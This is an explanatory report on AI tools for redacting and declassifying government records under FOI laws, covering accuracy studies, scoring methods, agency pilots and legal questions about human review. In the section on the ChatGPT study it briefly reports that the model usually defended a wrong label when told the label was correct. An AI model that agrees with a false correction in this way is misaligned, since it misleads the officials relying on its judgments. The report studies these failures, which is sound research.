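The AERIUS reasoning fits searches best. When software blacks out a sentence, the resident can see that something was removed, and a judge can read the original. But if the software ranks an email too low for anyone to open, the resident will not know it exists, and a judge can examine only the search method. US courts already expect an agency to describe its search in reasonable detail, including the terms it used and the places it looked. Requiring it to disclose the cut-off score and the results of a test on the emails below that score would be a modest step.

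The Arkansas ruling is harder to apply. US agencies can usually change their internal working methods without inviting public comment, and a court might treat a new redaction tool as one of these. The argument for notice would be stronger if the department told its software to withhold all recommendations less than a year old, because that would change what the public could obtain. FOIA separately requires agencies to make public their staff manuals and any instructions to staff that affect the public. A standing instruction to a language model serves much the same purpose as a line in a manual, though an agency could object that software does not count as staff.

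Agencies may also want to keep such instructions secret because people would exploit them, as the Dutch government argued about SyRI. The resident cannot exploit them, since the bridge emails have already been written. But officials who knew that the software looked for phrases such as "I recommend" could add one to any future email they wanted to keep private. That would be a reason for an officer to check what the software flags, but not a strong reason to hide the instructions from the public, because the officials would probably know about them already.

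## How accurately do language models identify exempt material?

Published tests suggest that a language model can find about 80% of the sentences that experts regard as deliberative, meaning the advice and opinions that US agencies may withhold under Exemption 5. Nearly half of the sentences it flags are not deliberative. The tests used 1990s White House papers and models much weaker than today's best, so AI can probably do better now. It is hard to say how much better, partly because even FOIA lawyers disagree about whether some sentences are deliberative.

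Research on the US exemptions has focused on the deliberative process privilege, while researchers in Britain have studied the exemptions for personal information and international relations.

### Scoring the mistakes

Researchers often combine recall (the share of exempt sentences found) and precision (the share of flags that are right) into one score. The F1 score gives them equal weight, while the F2 score favours recall. If P is precision and R is recall:

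F2 = 5PR ÷ (4P + R)

Suppose a system checks 10,000 sentences, of which 1,000 are exempt, with a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.60:

- **Missed:** it finds 900 exempt sentences and misses 100.
- **Wrongly flagged:** it flags 900 ÷ 0.60 = 1,500 sentences, of which 600 are releasable.
- **F2:** (5 × 0.60 × 0.90) ÷ (4 × 0.60 + 0.90) = 2.70 ÷ 3.30, or about 0.82.

If recall were 0.60 and precision 0.90, the F1 score would still be 0.72, but F2 would fall to 0.64. Rewriting the formula in numbers of sentences makes the reason clearer:

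F2 = 5 × found ÷ (5 × found + 4 × missed + wrongly flagged)

In *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, Larooij and Graus (2026) prefer the F2 score because failing to redact something sensitive can do much more harm than suggesting too many redactions. F2 counts each missed sentence as heavily as four wrongly flagged ones.

That reasoning suits a home phone number, which an agency cannot take back after publishing it. It is weaker for advice, which a US agency may withhold only if it foresees harm from release. Some of the "missed" sentences may therefore be ones the agency should have released. FOI laws also start from a right of access and do not treat one leak as equal to four wrongful refusals.

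An F2 score also means little unless you know how much of the material is exempt. A system that flagged all 10,000 sentences in the example would score 0.36. If half of the sentences were exempt, the same useless system would score 0.83, slightly more than the good system.

### Early tests on White House papers

To test software on exempt material, researchers need records that officials could have withheld but that the public can now read. Baron, Sayed and Oard (2021), in *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records*, used such records from the Clinton presidential library. The records came from the files of Elena Kagan and Cynthia Rice, who both worked on domestic policy in the White House. Baron, a FOIA lawyer, labelled about 2,700 paragraphs as exempt or not, and a second FOIA lawyer independently labelled 447 of them.

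The team trained simple programs to learn which words tend to appear in exempt paragraphs. When the training and test paragraphs came from the same official's files and had the same reviewer, the best programs reached an F1 of roughly 0.70 to 0.83. The best program trained on Kagan's files scored only 0.57 on Rice's.

Even these results were partly due to headers and signature blocks, which are easy to recognise. In tests without them, programs tested on a new official's files or a different reviewer's labels did no better than flagging every paragraph. An agency that trained such a program on one department's records would have had little reason to trust it on another's.

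Searching for keywords also worked badly. A search using Baron's list, which included "recommendation", "proposal" and "candid", found only about 30% of the exempt paragraphs. In one trained program, the 20 words that counted most towards an exempt label included just one from his list, "option".

*Using ChatGPT for the FOIA Exemption 5 Deliberative Process Privilege* (Baron, Rollings and Oard, 2023) tested ChatGPT-3.5 on 1,719 of the paragraphs. The five prompts ranged from a bare question about Exemption 5 to one that included the document's heading and asked for reasons and case law. The best F1 was 0.58, lower than the 0.62 that calling every paragraph exempt would have scored.

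ChatGPT made some basic mistakes. A memo on compensation for uranium miners with lung cancer set out two alternatives, and ChatGPT labeled Option B as exempt advice but Option A as a final decision. It also usually defended a wrong label if the researchers told it the label was correct. Including the heading improved the results, perhaps because it showed who had written to whom.

A team at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, then divided the papers into sentences for a redaction tool called the FOIA Assistant. The team marked the sentences that were deliberative regardless of context. This made the task easier for software that reads one sentence at a time, because some of Baron's paragraphs were exempt only in light of the surrounding text.

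MITRE's best model was BERT, an early language model that developers train further on labelled examples. It achieved a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.71. Larooij and Graus point out that the training data included sentences from the same officials' files as the test data. When MITRE tested BERT separately on the most difficult batch of papers, its recall was 0.57.

Giannella, Branting and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Automated Detection of FOIA Deliberative Process Privilege Content*, went back to analyzing whole paragraphs. They improved the earlier programs by adding more complex language features to simple word counts, and BERT did better still. They again measured these gains on the White House papers, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would handle another agency's records.

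### A small model that an agency can run itself

Agencies often cannot send unreviewed records to an outside company's AI service, for legal or political reasons. Larooij and Graus therefore tested Qwen3.5 9B, a freely available model small enough to run on a single graphics card. They compared it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap commercial model from Google. Both models labelled 4,502 sentences from MITRE's version of the papers, and 1,291 of those sentences (29%) were deliberative.

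The researchers tried eight ways of using each model. The simplest was to ask whether a sentence would be "considered deliberative under FOIA exemption 5". Other versions added five labelled examples, either random ones or ones the model had previously got wrong. Another explained the law and told the model to say first whether the decision was still open, then whether the sentence expressed an opinion instead of a fact, before giving a label.

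The remaining versions ran the model several times on the same sentence. In the "vote", a second run responded to the first answer, and a third broke any tie. In the "critic" versions, the second run looked for flaws in the first one's reasoning, and a third judged between them if they disagreed.

| Method | Qwen precision | Qwen recall | Qwen F2 | Gemini F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
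| Random examples | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Hard examples | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Steps | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Steps and hard examples | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Vote | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Steps and critic | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Steps, hard examples and critic | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.69 |

Qwen did best when given steps and hard examples, and came very close to Gemini's best result. That is good news for agencies that must keep records on their own computers. But this version of Qwen missed about 258 deliberative sentences and wrongly flagged about 873 others. Flagging every sentence would have scored 0.67, and only two of the eight Qwen versions beat that.

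On the hardest batch, the same method raised Qwen's recall to 0.75 and Gemini's to 0.83, with precision about as high as in MITRE's tests. This is probably the study's most encouraging result, because neither model needed training on similar papers.

The prompts that helped Qwen did not generally help Gemini, which did best overall with the simple question. An agency that changes models therefore cannot assume that its prompt will work equally well, and would need to test the prompt again with the new model.

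Adding a critic made Qwen much worse at finding deliberative sentences. Larooij and Graus examined 1,538 cases in which the judge sided with the critic against the first answer. These decisions changed 1,087 labels to "not deliberative", 476 of them wrongly, and 451 to "deliberative", 322 of them wrongly. Overall, the critic and judge introduced 798 errors and corrected 740, so a second automated check does not always improve accuracy, at least with a small model.

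Among the sentences that all eight versions labelled correctly, 85% of the deliberative ones contained a first-person word such as "I" or "we", compared with 35% of the others, and 75% contained a verb such as "could" or "should", compared with 17% of the others. This doesn't prove that the model relied on those words, but it makes it more plausible that an official could get an ordinary factual sentence flagged by adding "I think we should note that".

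The wording of the sentences revealed much less about when they were written relative to a decision. Words such as "soon" and "tomorrow" were rare in both groups, and the past tense was almost as common in deliberative sentences (47%) as in the others (53%). The wording of the bridge engineer's recommendation reveals just as little about when it was written.

### Choosing between leaks and secrecy

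Classification software often gives each passage a score and flags those above a cut-off, or threshold. Lowering the cut-off catches more exempt material but also flags more that the agency should release. Suppose the system that checked 10,000 sentences had three possible settings:

| Cut-off | Exempt sentences missed | Releasable sentences flagged | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 1,820 | 0.72 |
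| Middle | 100 | 600 | 0.82 |
| High | 300 | 100 | 0.73 |

If nobody checked the results, the low setting would leak 20 exempt sentences and hide 1,820 that people have a right to see. The high setting would leak 300 and hide 100. The two settings have almost the same F2 score, although they would produce very different releases.

The middle setting has the best F2 only because the formula counts a leak as four times as bad as a wrongful withholding. An agency that considered them equally bad would prefer the high setting, and one that considered a leak 20 times as bad would prefer the low one. No accuracy test can show which ratio is right, so the cut-off is a policy choice. An agency might reasonably choose a different cut-off for each exemption, because leaking an informant's name could get someone killed, while leaking an engineer's advice about the colour of the railings would probably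 do no harm.

Changing the prompt can have a similar effect to moving a cut-off. In Larooij and Graus's test, with the vote, Qwen missed about 775 deliberative sentences and wrongly flagged about 155. With steps and hard examples, it missed about 258 and wrongly flagged about 873. A technician who replaced the first method with the second would make the agency withhold more, perhaps thinking of the change as a technical upgrade.

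Precision also depends on how much exempt material the records contain. Baron mostly skipped documents that were unlikely to contain any, and MITRE left one batch out of its tests because only 8% of its sentences were deliberative. If Qwen caught 80% of the deliberative sentences in that batch and wrongly flagged 27% of the rest, as it did in the others, its precision would fall from 54% to about 20%, and four out of five flags would be wrong. An agency with mostly factual records could therefore find the tool much less useful than it was in the published tests.

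Finally, agencies release whole documents, which can contain several exempt sentences. If a system catches each exempt sentence 80% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it has only a 33% chance of catching all of them in an email with five. In practice, the mistakes would tend to cluster because similar sentences often confuse a model in the same way, so the true chance would probably be higher, though it would still be well below 80% for most long documents.

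### When experts disagree about the answers

All of these scores depend on the labels being right. Baron and the second lawyer labelled the same 447 paragraphs. Baron marked 166 as exempt, and the other lawyer marked 229. They agreed on 372 paragraphs, or 83%.

Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on about 50% of paragraphs. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement achieved beyond chance by the maximum possible beyond chance: (0.832 − 0.497) ÷ (1 − 0.497) = 0.67. Baron and colleagues describe this as substantial agreement, but the lawyers' remaining disagreements also provide a comparison for the models' mistakes. Baron's F2 is 0.74 when the second lawyer's labels are treated as correct, the same as Gemini's best. The second lawyer's F2 is 0.90 when Baron's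 labels are treated as correct. The comparison with Gemini is loose because the lawyers labelled paragraphs and the model labelled sentences.

Many of the disagreements were about "talking points", notes that prepare an official to announce a policy. Courts have reached conflicting conclusions about whether the privilege covers them. More computing power cannot produce the right label for such a paragraph if the law has not settled on one. A model could flag the paragraph as disputed, but it would have earned no credit for that in these tests.

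The two lawyers then discussed their differences and agreed on every paragraph. Baron changed 60 of his labels, 58 of them from releasable to exempt. He had labelled the other batches alone, so they probably contain similar judgments that he would have changed after talking to a colleague. Later researchers used those labels, and some of the "errors" they counted may have been defensible.

Using decisions that officials have already made is a cheaper way to get the answers for a test, and can make the test much larger, but those decisions may be wrong. A model trained on the FBI's redactions in the Associated Press case would have learned to withhold factual corrections to a draft report, which the D.C. Circuit held were not privileged. If the model were then tested on more of the FBI's redactions, it could score highly by repeating the FBI's mistake.

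Classification markings left in a document can also inflate a model's score. Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, collected US diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks had published. The officials who wrote the cables had given each one a security classification, and often repeated it in the text with codes such as "(S)" for secret. A simple program scored an F1 of 99% on the raw cables, but 87% on a set of 16,000 with these markings removed. BERT scored 89% on the cleaned set.

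The same problem could affect FOI software trained on records that staff had already stamped "privileged" or "draft". It might do very well in testing but much worse on unmarked emails. Removing the stamps would help, but would not show whether staff were right to apply them. A cable's classification likewise records what an official thought when writing it, which may be a poor guide to what the government needs to keep secret decades later.

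The White House papers are a limited test because they come from two officials in one administration and predate the chat messages that agencies now have to search. Both the papers and Baron's labels are also public, so newer models may have seen them during training. A secret test would avoid this problem, but other researchers could not check it. A British team used 3,801 government documents, but 502 of them contained sensitive personal or diplomatic information, so the team could not share the collection.

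It is also unclear how well ordinary FOI officers would do. Baron and colleagues noted in their ChatGPT study that they had no comparable measure of human accuracy on Exemption 5. A model that misses 20% of exempt sentences might still miss fewer than a tired officer reading the 400th email. Without that measurement, an agency cannot tell whether the software would make its decisions better or worse.

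### What stronger models can do

The Exemption 5 tests are out of date. The best commercial model that Larooij and Graus tested was a cheap one designed for speed, and the most capable models now available, called frontier models, are far better. There seems to be no published test of a frontier model on an FOI exemption, so the evidence about them comes from related tasks.

The closest evidence concerns privacy. In *RedactionBench*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) asked models to remove personal information from documents including emails, government forms and medical records. The documents contained some items that the researchers thought anyone should redact, and others that depended on context. On 48 of the documents, frontier models that could edit the files averaged 0.81 on the researchers' own measure, while the combined choices of 85 human participants scored 0.77.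 The models averaged 0.71 on the full set of 200 documents.

The people in that comparison were not FOI officers, and the researchers left out the documents that usually need specialists. In most documents, the scoring also leaves out the hardest question, which is whether to redact a context-dependent item. A model gets the same score either way, as long as any redaction has the right boundaries. The 0.81 therefore mainly measures whether a model can find the obvious items without redacting too much else.

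The human results show why the researchers scored it that way. On average, participants redacted 89% of the obvious items and left 94% of the safe text alone, but redacted only 48% of the context-dependent items. Some redacted nearly all of these and others hardly any. FOI law gives officers more guidance than the participants had, so officers might agree more often. Even so, the study suggests that software can handle the engineer's home number more reliably than a job title that may or may not identify someone.

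A good redaction also has to prevent people from working out what was removed. *RedacBench* (2026) tests this by having strong language models try to infer the removed information from what remains. This method could catch the problem with Harlow Steel's price, which anyone could calculate from the number of bearings and their total cost, but only if the models had both documents. Even if the models failed, a better-informed person might still succeed.

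Language models have had mixed but often impressive results on broader legal tasks. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) describes earlier research in which GPT-4's summaries of Supreme Court opinions matched or surpassed those of human experts. In another study, GPT-4o accurately predicted the outcomes of real cases after reading the facts and model-written arguments for both sides. Like FOI work, these tasks require close reading of legal material. But the parties to a court case have already gathered the facts, while an FOI officer may have to find them.

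*Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) compared models with top candidates in Indian law exams. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the best human scores on all four objective exams. On three written papers, however, all five graders gave the human answers higher total marks, by 9 to 50 marks depending on the grader. More recent models may have closed this gap. The results still suggest that a high score on questions with fixed answers, which exemption labelling more closely resembles, may not carry over to reasoned argument.

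*Confidently Wrong* (2026) examines rules with chains of exceptions, like those that limit the protection for advice. It evaluates GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on classification tasks from LegalBench, a collection of legal tests. The tasks included deciding whether a statement was hearsay and whether a contract contained a promise not to sue.

A purpose-built system that applies explicit rules did significantly better overall than GPT-5.4. The paper advises caution about that result and does not treat it as a measure of the best GPT-5.4 could do. Still, the result suggests that FOI software could sensibly use a language model to identify what a passage says and a fixed rule to check the dates and other conditions.

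A frontier model would probably beat Qwen on the White House papers, perhaps by a wide margin. Its score might still be well short of perfect, because an answer that differed from a doubtful label would be marked wrong even if it were legally better supported.

### What a correct label leaves out

Even a perfect score on these tests would show accuracy on only part of the legal decision. Baron and colleagues chose not to label foreseeable harm, because judging it can require knowledge of agency policy and current events that is not in the document. They also treated final versions as drafts so that their programs would not have to tell the two apart.

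MITRE's sentence labels also don't show whether the decision had already been made. A model could correctly label the engineer's recommendation as deliberative even if she had sent it a week after the road closed, when the privilege would no longer cover it.

The White House labels also lack the public interest judgment that Australian and British officials must make. To add it, researchers would have to match the US exemption to its nearest local equivalent and also decide how much the public needed to know about each subject at the time of the request. Two reasonable officials might disagree about that more often than Baron and his colleague did about talking points.

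Researchers could build a more demanding test by giving a model the email together with the decision file, earlier releases and any third-party objections, then asking it to identify the decision, the likely harm and the evidence for each. Court rulings would supply some of the answers. The test could also include cases where evidence is missing and the model should ask for it. Requests that end in court are unusually contentious, so the results would not represent everyday FOI work, but the test would cover the findings an agency must make before it can lawfully withhold the engineer's advice.

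## What have agencies' own systems done so far?

Most of the tools that agencies have described propose redactions for staff to approve or reject. The US State Department has gone further, declassifying tens of thousands of old diplomatic cables that a model cleared and no reviewer read, although people made every decision to keep a cable secret. It has published more about its errors than other agencies, which mostly report how fast their software works.

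### Tools that propose redactions

*Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover* (Yildirim, 2026) summarises a September 2026 Washington Post investigation into how US agencies were using AI on information requests. Customs and Border Protection is acquiring a tool from Google, the Interior Department uses tools from Microsoft, and the Justice Department uses tools from the AI company Veritone. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is developing its own tool, called FRED, with a contractor the Post did not name. Employees still review the software's recommendations, and the government expects the tools to "significantly reduce" processing times. Yildirim reports no accuracy figures for any of the tools.

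Agencies use the term "AI" loosely, so it is hard to tell how common AI tools are. Volunteers for MuckRock's *Two years of government reports hint at future of AI in FOIA* read more than a hundred reports that agencies sent to the Attorney General in 2023 and 2024. Many described older legal search software that removes duplicates or finds every phone number in a set of documents. Only a few agencies were testing anything newer. The US National Archives, for example, was testing a system meant to search by content and redact automatically.

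HHS has published the most detailed account of a redaction tool. It launched a "Radical Transparency" website with tens of thousands of records on 24 November 2026 (HHS, 2026). *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches 'radical transparency' website* (Robles, 2026) reported on the department's AI trial six days later. HHS's *SI FOIA Pilot Overview* calls the system "Super Intelligence" but does not identify the model behind it or mention FRED. The software finds duplicates, helps to judge relevance, and proposes redactions for privacy, trade secrets and other exemptions, with reasons for each. The department says human analysts review and approve all its suggestions.

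In one test the software processed 13,089 pages in just over eight hours and applied 148,813 redactions, about 11 a page. If an analyst spent ten seconds on each, checking them all would take about 413 hours, or more than ten working weeks. HHS reports that "in the pages manually reviewed" the software missed no names, personal addresses or identifying numbers, which suggests that analysts checked only some of the pages.

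HHS does not say how many pages the analysts checked, and the number matters. If the software missed a name on one page in every 1,000, analysts who checked 400 pages at random would have a 67% chance of finding no errors, even though about 13 pages in the full set would reveal someone's name.

The department also reports an error rate below 5% for records submitted for its review, but it doesn't define an error. The rate could be the share of redactions that were wrong, the share of pages with a mistake, or something else. If it is the share of redactions, up to about 7,400 of the 148,813 could have been wrong. HHS gives no separate figure for text that the software blacked out unnecessarily.

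British Columbia uses AI more narrowly, to find names, addresses and phone numbers that analysts often redact. A contractor called AOT Technologies built the tool, which uses Microsoft software. In the bridge email, it would probably highlight the engineer's home number and leave her recommendation for an officer to consider. The province says its experts always decide what to redact (Follett Hosgood and Phan Nay, 2026, *BC Government Is Using AI to Redact Personal Information*). An AOT employee estimated that the tool could shorten response times by up to a week, but the province has not published error rates.

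The tool may take on more tasks. The same employee wrote that the ministry was looking into using AI to redact non-personal information and redirect requests to other public bodies. Three Canadian federal departments, including National Defence, are designing their own redaction tools.

### How the State Department reviews old cables

Under an executive order, classified records of permanent historical value lose their classification automatically after 25 years unless a review finds grounds to exempt them. This process is separate from FOIA, but it also requires someone to read documents and decide what must stay secret. At the State Department, these records include cables, which are formal messages between the department and its posts abroad. Jeffery Charlston, who ran the review programme, wrote in an article for the American Historical Association (2023) that his staff reviewed over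 100,000 cables a year and would need to review more than 650,000 a year by 2030.

The department began a pilot in October 2022. Its data scientists trained a model on decisions reviewers made in 2020 and 2021 about cables from 1995 and 1996. They tested it on cables from 1997, which people had also reviewed. The model only sorts cables and does not write explanations. Charlston notes that it does not understand the information it categorises.

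Stehle, Gersch and colleagues (2024) describe how the sorting works in *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests*. The model gives each cable a score from 0 to 1. A score near 0 means the cable resembles those that reviewers declassified, and a score near 1 means it resembles those they exempted. The model clears cables that score below 0.10, marks those above 0.90 exempt, and sends the rest to a person.

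In 2023 the department used this method on 121,536 cables from 1998. The model at first cleared 72,891, marked 1,427 exempt and left 47,218 for people to decide. Reviewers checked a random sample of the cleared cables and all the exempt ones. The data scientists retrained the model using the results and ran it again, and reviewers did a second check:

| | First run | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
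| Model cleared | 60% | 91% |
| Model marked exempt | 1% | 1% |
| Model left to people | 39% | 8% |
| Cleared cables in the check | 1,587 | 2,037 |
| Reviewers agreed with clearing | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Exempt cables in the check | 1,427 | 405 |
| Reviewers agreed with exempting | 86.9% | 58.1% |

The department declassified 98% of the cables and exempted 2%, although other agencies could still object to the release of their own information. Reviewers made the decision for about a fifth of the cables, including every exemption. The department accepted the model's prediction for the rest, about 97,000 cables.

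Those 97,000 decisions were automated, since no person decided the individual case. The State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024) promises that "humans will always be in the loop", but for most cables people only trained the model and checked samples. This is easier to defend than it would be for refusals, because the executive order makes declassification the default and requires a review only to justify continued secrecy. People carried out that review whenever the department withheld a cable.

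The low agreement on exemptions in the second check is harder to interpret. Reviewers disagreed with the model on about 170 of the 405 cables and would presumably have declassified them. The data scientists, who had expected 85% agreement, concluded that the reviewers had misread the declassification guidance, and the department reinforced its policy with them. The data scientists may well be right, which would show that a model can expose inconsistent human decisions. But the reviewers were also supposed to check the model, and Stehle and colleagues don't report an agreement rate after the correction. An independent reviewer could have established who was right.

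By June 2024 the model had reviewed 450,000 cables, and the department had started testing it on other kinds of files. The first cables the department published as part of the project dated from 1997, so people had already reviewed them during the pilot.

The department has been more cautious with FOIA requests. Stehle and colleagues call FOIA review "a highly specialized task" and suggest using simple AI for other parts of the process, such as finding earlier requests on the same subject. According to the State Department's *Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2025), a pilot that matched requests to records already released had ended, and analysts were still helping to refine the tool. Software also tags emails as personal or as news clippings so staff can exclude them from searches.

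### Why 97% agreement can mean very little

Officials have usually described the cable model's performance with a single figure. One official told Government Executive (2023) that the model's decisions matched those of human reviewers on about 96% of more than 78,000 cables in the 1997 test. Federal News Network reported that Eric Stein, a senior State Department official, put the model's accuracy at 97% of a human's and attributed some of the remaining 3% to problems with the data.

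Reviewers declassify nearly all cables, so agreeing with them 96% or 97% of the time does not by itself show that the model learned anything useful. The share of cables that reviewers declassify is the *base rate*. It was 98% for the 1998 cables, so a rule that declassified everything would have agreed with reviewers 98% of the time. The base rate for 1997 may have been different.

Suppose reviewers would exempt 200 of 10,000 cables, and compare that rule with two imaginary models:

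| | Agreement | Exempt cables caught | Other cables wrongly marked exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declassify everything | 98% | 0 of 200 | 0 |
| Model A | 97% | 180 of 200 | 280 |
| Model B | 99% | 100 of 200 | 0 |

Model A has the lowest agreement rate but catches the most secrets. An agency that wanted to protect secrets, and had the staff to check the 460 cables Model A flagged, would probably prefer it to Model B. The agency could not make that choice from agreement rates alone, so it needs to count errors on exempt cables separately.

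Charlston reported that in the 1997 test the model was right on 99.29% of the cables it cleared but only 81.43% of those it marked exempt. He described the lower figure as the result of deliberate caution, since a person would check every exemption anyway. Both figures group cables by the model's answer, so neither gives recall, the share of all exempt cables that the model identified.

The published samples allow a rough estimate of the share of exempt cables that the whole process caught. Reviewers disagreed with 0.5% of the cleared cables in the second check. If the same was true of all 97,000 cables that the department accepted from the model, reviewers would have exempted about 490 of them. Reviewers did exempt about 2,400, so the process would have caught roughly 83% of the exempt cables. Using the 0.1% disagreement from the first check, it would have caught about 96%. The first estimate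 depends on about ten cables and the second on one or two, so the true figure could easily be outside this range.

These results don't make the project a failure, since tired reviewers who read 121,536 cables in full would also miss some secrets, and many 25-year-old secrets are probably harmless. But "99.5% agreement" and "missed one in six" could describe the same results, and an agency that published only the agreement rate would leave out the miss rate, which matters most for security.

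The cable figures are also weak evidence about FOIA redaction. The model classifies whole cables that are 25 years old and fairly uniform in format, while an FOI officer often has to decide which sentences to remove from a recent email. In most US decisions on exemptions, agencies release records only in part, so a rule of releasing everything would usually be wrong.

### What British authorities had in place

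In *AI-Driven Document Redaction in UK Public Authorities*, Chen (2025) surveyed the use of such tools by sending FOI requests to 44 authorities in October 2024: ten National Health Service trusts, ten government bodies and the 24 universities of the Russell Group, an association of research universities. The requests asked about redaction standards, software, human review, training and difficulties. When an authority refused because answering would cost too much, Chen narrowed the request.

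Thirty authorities replied, including nine of the health trusts and 17 of the universities but only four of the government bodies. Only one was using AI for redaction. It was introducing Smartbox.ai to find personal information, and a member of staff would then review the proposed redactions.

Half of the 30 authorities, 13 universities and two health trusts, replied that they did not hold the information Chen had asked for. Chen takes this to mean they had no formal redaction guidelines or procedures. The London School of Economics, for example, wrote that "no standards are used" beyond FOI and data protection law. Six authorities reported some training in redaction, seven said they provided none, and 17 held no information about it.

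The survey probably underestimates how many authorities use AI now, because it is two years old, most of the government bodies did not answer, and an authority can use software without having a document that describes it. Chen chose the authorities for variety rather than at random, so the result does not show that one in 30 British public bodies uses AI. The result does fit other evidence that manual redaction remains common. The National Archives in London, for instance, told a requester that it used no AI tools for redaction.

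The missing policies may be the more important finding. An authority that has never written down how staff should redact a job title has no agreed standard for judging whether software does it correctly. If it buys software before settling such questions, its redactions could become more consistent without becoming more lawful.

### Faster answers or more secrecy?

The main argument for these tools is that delay also denies access. The US Department of Education took 171 days on average to process a simple request in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Marshall's article for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He reports that many journalists have given up using FOIA for anything with a shorter deadline than a book. If the transport department took that long to release the bridge engineer's warning, lorries might cross the bridge for nearly six months before the public learned that its bearings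 were cracked.

The volume of records strengthens the argument. Charlston's reviewers could process just over one terabyte of data a year, while the Obama presidential library holds about 250, much of it from a period whose secrets will come up for review in the 2030s. Even a much larger staff could not clear that by hand. In *State Department Launches AI Pilot Program for FOIA Processing* (2023), a post on its blog Unredacted, the National Security Archive, which campaigns against excessive secrecy, called the pilot "good news" and said agencies would need machine learning as their backlogs grew.

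More staff would still help with ordinary requests. The Department of Education lost 54% of its full-time FOIA staff between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years, according to OGIS. Evan Light, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Follett Hosgood and Phan Nay that governments should train and hire more people. In British Columbia, the number of requests fell sharply after the province introduced a $10 fee in 2021, yet the province became less likely to meet its deadlines. The average number of pages per response also grew by 86% over five years, and a redaction tool might speed up that kind of work.

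Critics fear that software will make excessive redaction easier. Cuillier told the Post that it could give the government "a very powerful tool for secrecy". Marshall warned in MuckRock's article that models may learn from agencies that have withheld more than the law allows. An officer who redacts too much by hand has to spend time doing it, whereas software could quickly repeat the same excessive redactions across thousands of documents before anyone appeals.

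Agencies also have a stronger incentive to avoid wrongful releases than unnecessary redactions. The news may cover it when an agency publishes a victim's name, as the Justice Department did when it released files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, but usually nobody outside the agency can tell when it blacks out a harmless sentence. A manager who adjusts a tool after each complaint will therefore tend to make it withhold more. HHS reported no missed names but gave no figure for unnecessary redactions, which reflects the same priority.

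The State Department's project shows that automation can work differently. Its model could clear a cable for release without human review but could not withhold one, so it mostly sped up disclosure. A FOIA tool could likewise release clearly harmless passages and send every proposed redaction to an officer. Automatic release would be riskier for recent emails than for old cables, because a home phone number in a recent email may still be in use.

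In 2025 the State Department reported that lawsuits involved about 1% of its FOIA requests but took up about 90% of its reviewers' resources. Most of the suits were over missed deadlines, so faster answers could prevent lawsuits and free staff for other requests. But if the department answered on time and redacted too much, requesters might sue over the redactions instead, and those cases could take even more work to defend.

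### Evidence that could settle the argument

Marshall wants agencies to test whether AI helps them disclose as much non-exempt information as possible, as quickly as possible. Pages processed per hour cannot measure this, because a tool might redact an email in a second while the requester still waits months for the agency to search for records, consult a supplier or check the redactions.

A better test would compare requests handled with and without the tool. Suppose the transport department expects 400 similar requests next year. It could randomly assign half to the software, then compare how long the final responses took, how much text the department released and how many refusals changed on appeal. An experienced officer could review a sample from both groups without knowing which was which. If the department answered the AI group's requests faster without withholding more releasable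 text, the case for the tool would be strong. If it answered them faster but made more unlawful redactions, people would know how large both effects were but would still disagree about whether the speed was worth the extra errors.

Even without a trial, agencies could measure excessive redaction by checking a random sample. HHS could draw 400 of its 148,813 redactions and ask an experienced officer whether each was justified. At five minutes each, the review would take less than a week. If 40 were unjustified, the true rate of unjustified redactions would probably be between 7% and 13%. Finding missed names would require a separate and probably larger sample of the text that the software did not redact.

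No agency described here appears to have published such a comparison, or a rate of unnecessary redactions for a FOIA tool in live use. The State Department comes closest. It has reported sample sizes and separate agreement rates, but these are for declassification, and it has not reported recall. MITRE has published recall and precision for its FOIA Assistant's model, but those figures come from a research test on old White House papers.

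Outsiders have tried to get more information. MuckRock's *We asked federal agencies about their efforts to use AI in FOIA* describes requests to several agencies for contracts, assessments and audits relating to their tools. In one of these requests, *Auditing and testing of artificial intelligence FOIA programs*, Bergin asked the State Department for all its safety assessments and internal audits of the cable project and its other AI programmes. Follett Hosgood and Phan Nay asked to see British Columbia's contracts with AOT, and the ministry told them to submit an FOI request.

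## Does a human check make the decision a human one?

Agencies usually answer legal objections to redaction software by saying that a person reviews every suggestion. That answer is good only if the reviewer has the time and authority to reject a suggestion and really considers doing so. Approving suggestions as a formality satisfies neither data protection law nor the older rules of administrative law. Experiments suggest that software makes reviewers faster and often more accurate, but that reviewers may not catch its mistakes.

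### When a score becomes the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court, the CJEU, made it harder for organisations to avoid this restriction by having a person take the last step.

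A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held. It told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said lenders made the actual decisions.

The court held that the rule covered SCHUFA despite this. A German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Where a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is itself an automated decision. If it had counted only as preparation, nobody could have explained the result to OQ, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to do so and the bank would not have known how.

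The ruling depends on how much the score affects the outcome, so a human signature at the end does not by itself make the decision a human one. If officers at the transport department accepted nearly every redaction, similar reasoning would suggest that the software had made the decisions. But the court did not examine how carefully bank staff read applications, so it did not say how much checking would have been enough. The gap in protection would also be smaller if the department ran the software itself and could explain the results.

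### The British test

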